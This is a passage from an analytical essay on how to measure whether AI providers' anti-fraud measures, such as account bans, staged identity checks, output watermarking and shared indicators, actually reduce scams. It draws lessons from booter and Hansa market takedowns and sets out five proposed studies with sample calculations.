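A 2017 operation against the Hansa market seems to have done more. Dutch police secretly ran Hansa for about a month, while American authorities closed its larger rival, AlphaBay, and many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa. Van Wegberg and Verburgh, in *Lost in the Dream?* (2018), followed sellers from both markets to a third one. Those from Hansa were more likely to start again under new names, giving up the reputations they had built, because they feared exposure.

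### How much of this applies to AI access?

The closest equivalent to a booter is a reseller of AI access or a bot such as the one sold to romance scammers. Each serves many customers, who have to find it again after a ban. Providers might therefore disrupt fraud more by closing one such supplier than by banning as many separate users as it serves. The booter studies also suggest that the effects of large, coordinated actions last longer than those of single ones but still fade within months.

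Banning a fraud group probably has a shorter effect than closing a booter did. Unlike a booter, a compound that loses its ChatGPT accounts doesn't need customers to find its new account, and it has no seller's reputation to rebuild. Its best substitutes are legal and often free, whereas every alternative booter was another criminal service. Many booter customers were teenagers and gamers who could give up, and Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post by the Cambridge researchers, would count driving them away as a success. An organised group is less likely to give up because it has workers to feed and quotas to meet.

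The Hansa case applies better, because a provider that watched a group before banning it could make the group distrust its next provider. However, the fraud would continue while the provider watched.

### Five studies that would help

Providers and researchers could run at least five kinds of study with existing technology. Each would produce a different result depending on whether safeguards work.

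| What to measure | If safeguards constrain fraud | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Time from ban to return | Groups stay away for weeks or return much smaller, and don't grow elsewhere | Groups are back at full size within days, here or elsewhere |
| Price of resold access | Genuine access costs more and sales fall for weeks after enforcement | Price, quality and sales recover within days |
| Identity checks introduced in stages | Fraud falls where the checks start and doesn't rise elsewhere | Fraud doesn't fall, or moves to unchecked accounts |
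| Marked outputs in scam messages | The provider's mark becomes rarer and scammers send fewer or worse messages | The mark stays common, or unmarked messages take over |
| Indicators shared between providers | Groups on the shared list do less across all services than other groups | Both sets of groups carry on alike |

The first study needs to measure how active a group is after a ban, as well as how long it stays away. Suppose a group sends 1,000 messages a day, disappears for two days after a ban, and then sends 400 a day for the next 28 (invented figures). It was absent for only 7% of the month but sent 63% fewer messages than it would have at its earlier rate. The provider would also need to know whether the missing messages had moved to another model. The returns reported so far are individual cases, most of them not involving fraud, so they aren't enough to calculate the average absence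 or drop in activity.

The forum researchers' idea of tracking prices would work best with repeated test purchases from the same resellers. The buyers should check which model they receive, since a reseller under pressure may supply a worse one instead of raising its price. They should also compare the results with those from resellers of another provider's model that faced no new enforcement. But most customers in this market aren't criminals, and a price rise that drives students away may have little effect on a fraud group.

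Identity checks allow a stronger comparison if a provider introduces them to batches of accounts in a random order. Suppose fraud falls from 50 to 30 cases per 100,000 accounts in the batches with checks, and from 50 to 45 in the batches still without them. The estimated effect is a fall of 15 cases per 100,000, because five of the 20 would probably have disappeared anyway. But if banned groups buy unchecked accounts, fraud on those accounts will rise and make the checks look more effective than they are, so researchers also have to look at total fraud across all the batches. National loss figures wouldn't help, because a check on accounts used in Cambodia could protect victims in dozens of countries.

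Marked outputs could show which models scammers use without relying on interviews. A provider can hide a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, then look for it in chats that victims give to the police. Short messages contain too little text for this to work well, and translation or rewriting can remove the pattern. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues proposed that the provider instead search a record of its own outputs for similar text. This works better on rewritten text, but the provider has to keep its customers' conversations. With either method, the lack of a match doesn't rule out AI, since the message may have come from another provider's model.

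Shared indicators, such as phone numbers or payment details linked to a banned group, are the most promising subject for a trial. UK Finance and a large online platform have already tested whether banks' intelligence could improve the screening of advertisements, and detection of fraudulent ones rose by 30%. This shows that sharing can help a company find fraud, but not that fewer people lost money. A trial for AI providers should therefore also measure something outside their services, such as messages from linked WhatsApp accounts or payments into the group's cryptocurrency wallets.

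Wallet data may be sensitive enough to show whether a ban reduced fraud. Burns Koven reports that payments to romance-baiting scams drop noticeably during the week of the Chinese New Year holiday, even after Chainalysis adjusts for longer-term trends and the season. If a week off work shows up in the data, a ban that stopped a large group should too.

Companies can't investigate or share every case at once, so they could choose the order at random and compare the groups they have dealt with to those still waiting. They would get to every group within, say, two months, because it would be hard to justify leaving some known scammers alone just to create a comparison.

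Such a trial would need many cases. If half of the banned groups normally resumed work within 30 days, and sharing cut that to 30%, researchers would need about 90 groups in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If sharing cut it only to 40%, they would need more than 380 in each. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting just over 40 networks of all kinds in 20 months, so several providers would have to combine their cases.
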